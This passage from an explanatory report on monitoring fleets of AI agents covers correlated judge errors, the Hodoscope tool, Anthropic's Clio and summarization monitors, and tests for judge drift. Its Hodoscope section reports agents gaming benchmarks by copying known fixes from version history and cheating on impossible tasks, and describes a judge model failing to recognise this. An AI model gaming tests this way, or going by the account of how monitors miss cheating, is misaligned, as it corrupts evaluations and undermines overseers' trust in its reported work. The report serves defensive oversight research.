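Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two agents, removes nine-tenths of the gain. Such a correlation could arise if users bring harder tasks on some days than on others. At a correlation of 0.1, monitoring a million agents would detect the fall no better than monitoring 10,000. Waiting longer helps more if the shared influences change from day to day, in which case the average over ten days would show the fall at 3.4 standard deviations.

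A comparison group helps most. The company could give the update to a random half of its agents and compare the two halves on the same day. If harder tasks affect both halves equally, their effect cancels out in the comparison. At a correlation of 0.1, the 3-point fall would then be about 18 standard deviations instead of 1.1. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for changes that might make its agent less capable, which would allow this kind of comparison.

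### How often models make the same mistakes

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found high correlations between the errors of agents that answered the same questions. For two agents running the same model, the correlation was 0.68, so ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. For agents running different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

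These figures don't apply directly to the table above, because agents in a fleet mostly work on different tasks. With a correlation of 0.68, 10,000 agents would be equivalent to 1.5 independent agents if they all answered one question, but to about 1,400 if they were split into groups of ten and each group answered a different, unrelated question. A company that wants to measure its agents' average performance therefore learns more from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

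The correlations do apply directly when several judges score the same run. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

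More variety among the judges helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, measured a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges but still did better than any of its members. Buying models from several companies may not reduce correlated errors, however. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. It proposes auditing correlations across whole populations of models, in addition to testing each model.

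A shared mistake causes a monitor's false alarms to occur together. If an update gives thousands of agents a new but harmless behavior and the judge misclassifies it as a problem, the judge will flag all of them, and a second judge will often make the same error.

### Hodoscope and behaviours that one group shows more often

Comparing success rates doesn't help if agents succeed by cheating. A model acting as a judge can look for cheating, but it may not recognise a new kind. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in software. Some agents copied the correct repair from the project's version history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, called this a routine step and recognised the problem only after the researchers had described it.

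Their tool, released in April 2026, instead looks for actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others, and leaves it to a person to decide whether they are wrong. It works as follows:

1. **Summarise.** A language model describes each action, such as a command or a file edit, in about ten words and adds its likely purpose. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get nearly the same summary.
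2. **Map.** Another model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The software then arranges the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. **Compare.** For each group g, the software estimates how densely its actions cover each point p on the map. It then calculates

   Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p.

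A map coloured by Δ shows where the group's actions are unusually common. The software then ranks the group's actions for review. An action ranks higher if its Δ is large and if it is far from those already on the list, so reviewers don't keep seeing the same behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on more than 63,000 actions from three benchmarks. On Commit0, where agents rewrite deleted code, they compared 15 models and found that agents could recover the original code from the version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

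In the other two tests, the researchers rediscovered known problems. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's behaviour on these tasks with its behaviour on ordinary ones. On SWE-bench, they compared the model iQuest-Coder with four others. The table shows how far down the list a reviewer had to read to find the first action that met a strict definition of the misbehaviour.

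| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | 15 models | 2 kinds of task | 5 models |
| Actions in the misbehaving group | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Share of these that were misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| First misbehaviour on Hodoscope's list | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| The same without comparing groups | 1st | 62nd | 4th |
| In random order | 6th | 91st | 29th |
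| Misbehaviour among the first 20 on Hodoscope's list | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But its main idea, the comparison between groups, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, ranking the group's actions by how common they were worked almost as well. The last row shows that most of the first 20 actions did not match the definition, although some may have been another kind of misbehaviour.

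The positions in the table apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine. Someone reading 15 lists in parallel on Commit0 could need to read 15 actions to reach the first case, instead of one. In random order, it could take about 90. The test also counts an action as found once it appears on the list, whether or not a person would recognise it as cheating. In the case studies, the researchers themselves recognised the patterns within ten minutes, after reading at most 12 actions.

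### The comparisons behind one map

Across the three benchmarks, Hodoscope compares 22 groups and calculates a Δ for each of about 63,700 actions. Zhong and colleagues describe Δ as a visual guide rather than a statistical test, so it has no false positive rate. Even if all groups behaved identically, chance would make some regions denser in one group, and the software would still rank some action first. A company that repeated the comparison every day, by model version, customer and type of task, would see many of these chance differences.

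A team could measure these false alarms by randomly reassigning whole runs to the groups, recalculating the map and recording the largest Δ anywhere on it. After 1,000 repetitions, a Δ from the original grouping that exceeds 95% of these maxima would be unlikely to come from chance, however many points the software had compared. The team should shuffle whole runs rather than single actions, because one run may repeat the same command many times. This test would suit a comparison between random halves of a fleet, but it would be of little use for comparing different models, because their habits always differ somewhat and most of the differences are harmless.

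Hodoscope also needs a comparison group that does not share the behaviour. If all agents receive an update on the same day, they can only be compared with their own past runs, for which users may have set different tasks. Behaviour that appears in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions. At that rate, processing every action from five million runs a day, with 20 actions each, would cost almost $300,000 a day, though cheaper models did about as well in their tests. Detecting a widespread behaviour doesn't require processing every action. If the behaviour makes up 1% of actions, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 examples and cost about $30 to process.

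Reviewers can then add what they find to a judge's instructions, but this doesn't always help. When given six examples of cheating from Hodoscope, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of cheating runs at a false positive rate of 5%, up from 36%. The rate for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86% to 58%, possibly because it focused on the examples and overlooked other kinds of cheating.

### Summaries of real use at Anthropic

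Anthropic has used related methods on real traffic, mainly to find people who misuse its models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that summarises conversations, groups similar ones into thousands of clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Anthropic ran it on samples of up to a million conversations, and a run on 100,000 cost about $49. In one case, it showed that many accounts were requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, so a monitor that scored them one at a time had nothing to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, found they were acting together and removed them.

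Clusters can also reveal mistakes that a monitor repeats across similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster with how concerning a language model rated its conversations. The classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for résumé help and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Reviewers could use this comparison to correct a whole class of false alarms instead of closing each one individually.

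*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a second system, which summarises in two stages. It first reduces each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. A language model can then read hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and report on the overall pattern. Hundreds of requests to click a button may reveal a scheme to defraud advertisers, even if any one of them could be an ordinary software test. The report cites individual interactions so that a person can check it. Reviewers judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful.

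These tests cover real use, but they don't establish how often either system raises a false alarm about a pattern. Anthropic does not penalise accounts based on Clio's clusters alone, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Both systems were built to find harmful uses, and neither publication tests whether they could detect a small decline like those in Claude Code.

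### When the judge changes

A company that tracks its agents' average score needs the judge that scores them to stay the same. But the judge is usually another company's model, which may change without notice. Scoring more agents reduces the random error in the average but not the error caused by a change in the judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the product from changes in the judge by using *anchors*, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The judge regularly rescores them, mixed in with new work. A decline in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

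For each anchor, the software rescales the gap between the two scores to a number from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2.

Let q₀ be the average of g before monitoring starts. To detect a harsher judge, the software multiplies together the e-values

e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g),

where it chooses λ, the size of the bet, from earlier results only. A second product with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge. Suppose q₀ is 0.5, λ is 1 and the judge scores an item 0.2 below the human score. Then g is 0.4 and the product grows by a factor of 1.1. With five scoring criteria, two directions and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the threshold is 5 × 2/0.1 = 100. If every anchor gave the same result, the product would reach it after 49 anchors.

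A separate sequential test monitors the scores of new work. If only that test raises an alarm, the software attributes the change to the product. If the test on the anchors also raises an alarm, either before the new-work test does or within a set number of items after it, the software attributes the change to the judge.

### A rolling test and a sequential test on the same scores

Li compared this method with the common *rolling z-test*, which checks whether the average gap over a recent window differs from its normal value. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with one anchor scored for every five items. The streams came from two public datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries.

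| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm, sequential test | 3% | 3% |

The z-test used a 5% significance level but ran again after every anchor, up to 240 times per stream. An unchanged stream tested 240 times would have about 12 false alarms on average, but overlapping windows cluster these alarms, so some streams have none. The 3% is two streams out of 60, which is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, the mathematically guaranteed limit.

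When Li gave the judge stricter instructions for scoring summaries, the sequential test took a median of 205 items to raise an alarm, compared with 72 for the z-test. But on 10 of the 60 streams, the z-test had raised an alarm before anything changed.

Li also replaced the judge with a different version of the model, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the sequential test detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of the 60 streams in each dataset.

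Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores, the smaller set of anchors registered the change so late that the software attributed the drop to the product in 98 of 120 streams of chatbot answers. It never made this mistake with the larger set. A large fleet would need particular care, because a test that pools thousands of agents' scores would react to a changed judge very quickly, and the anchors would have to register the change just as quickly.

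Li pools the anchors across topics, so a judge that became harsher only on programming questions would be hard to detect. Li tests the product separately on each topic for this reason. In one experiment, a decline confined to one topic never triggered a test of the overall average. The anchors also can't show why the scores of new work fell. Users may have started to set harder tasks, which a company could check by also giving its agents a fixed set of tasks.

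### Simulated agents and outdated baselines

Li's streams consist of single answers, and Zhong and colleagues used benchmark runs, so neither study followed working agents over time. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a monitor for a bank's agents, but they test it on only 17 simulated ones, with random numbers in place of real reasoning. The monitor represents each agent's written reasoning as a list of 128 numbers and measures how far the average of the latest 100 runs has moved from a baseline of 500 runs.

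One way to set an alert threshold is to split the baseline in half and measure the distance between the halves. In this small simulation, about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk group exceeded that threshold, instead of the intended 5%. When an agent hasn't changed, the squared distance between two averages is on average proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. That is 0.008 for two halves of 250 and 0.012 for 500 runs against 100, or 50% more. With 128 numbers per run, the squared distance varies so little that a 50% increase puts almost every unchanged agent over the threshold. Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this by drawing random samples of 500 and 100 runs from the baseline. None of the ten unchanged agents then triggered an alert, and all seven agents with an artificial change did, though that change was large.

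A new version of the underlying model makes such a baseline obsolete. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend each affected agent until it has a new baseline, which takes at least 500 test runs for an agent in the highest risk group. If all the agents use the same model, this rule stops the whole fleet at once. Updating a few agents at a time would keep the others working and give the company a comparison group that still runs the old version.
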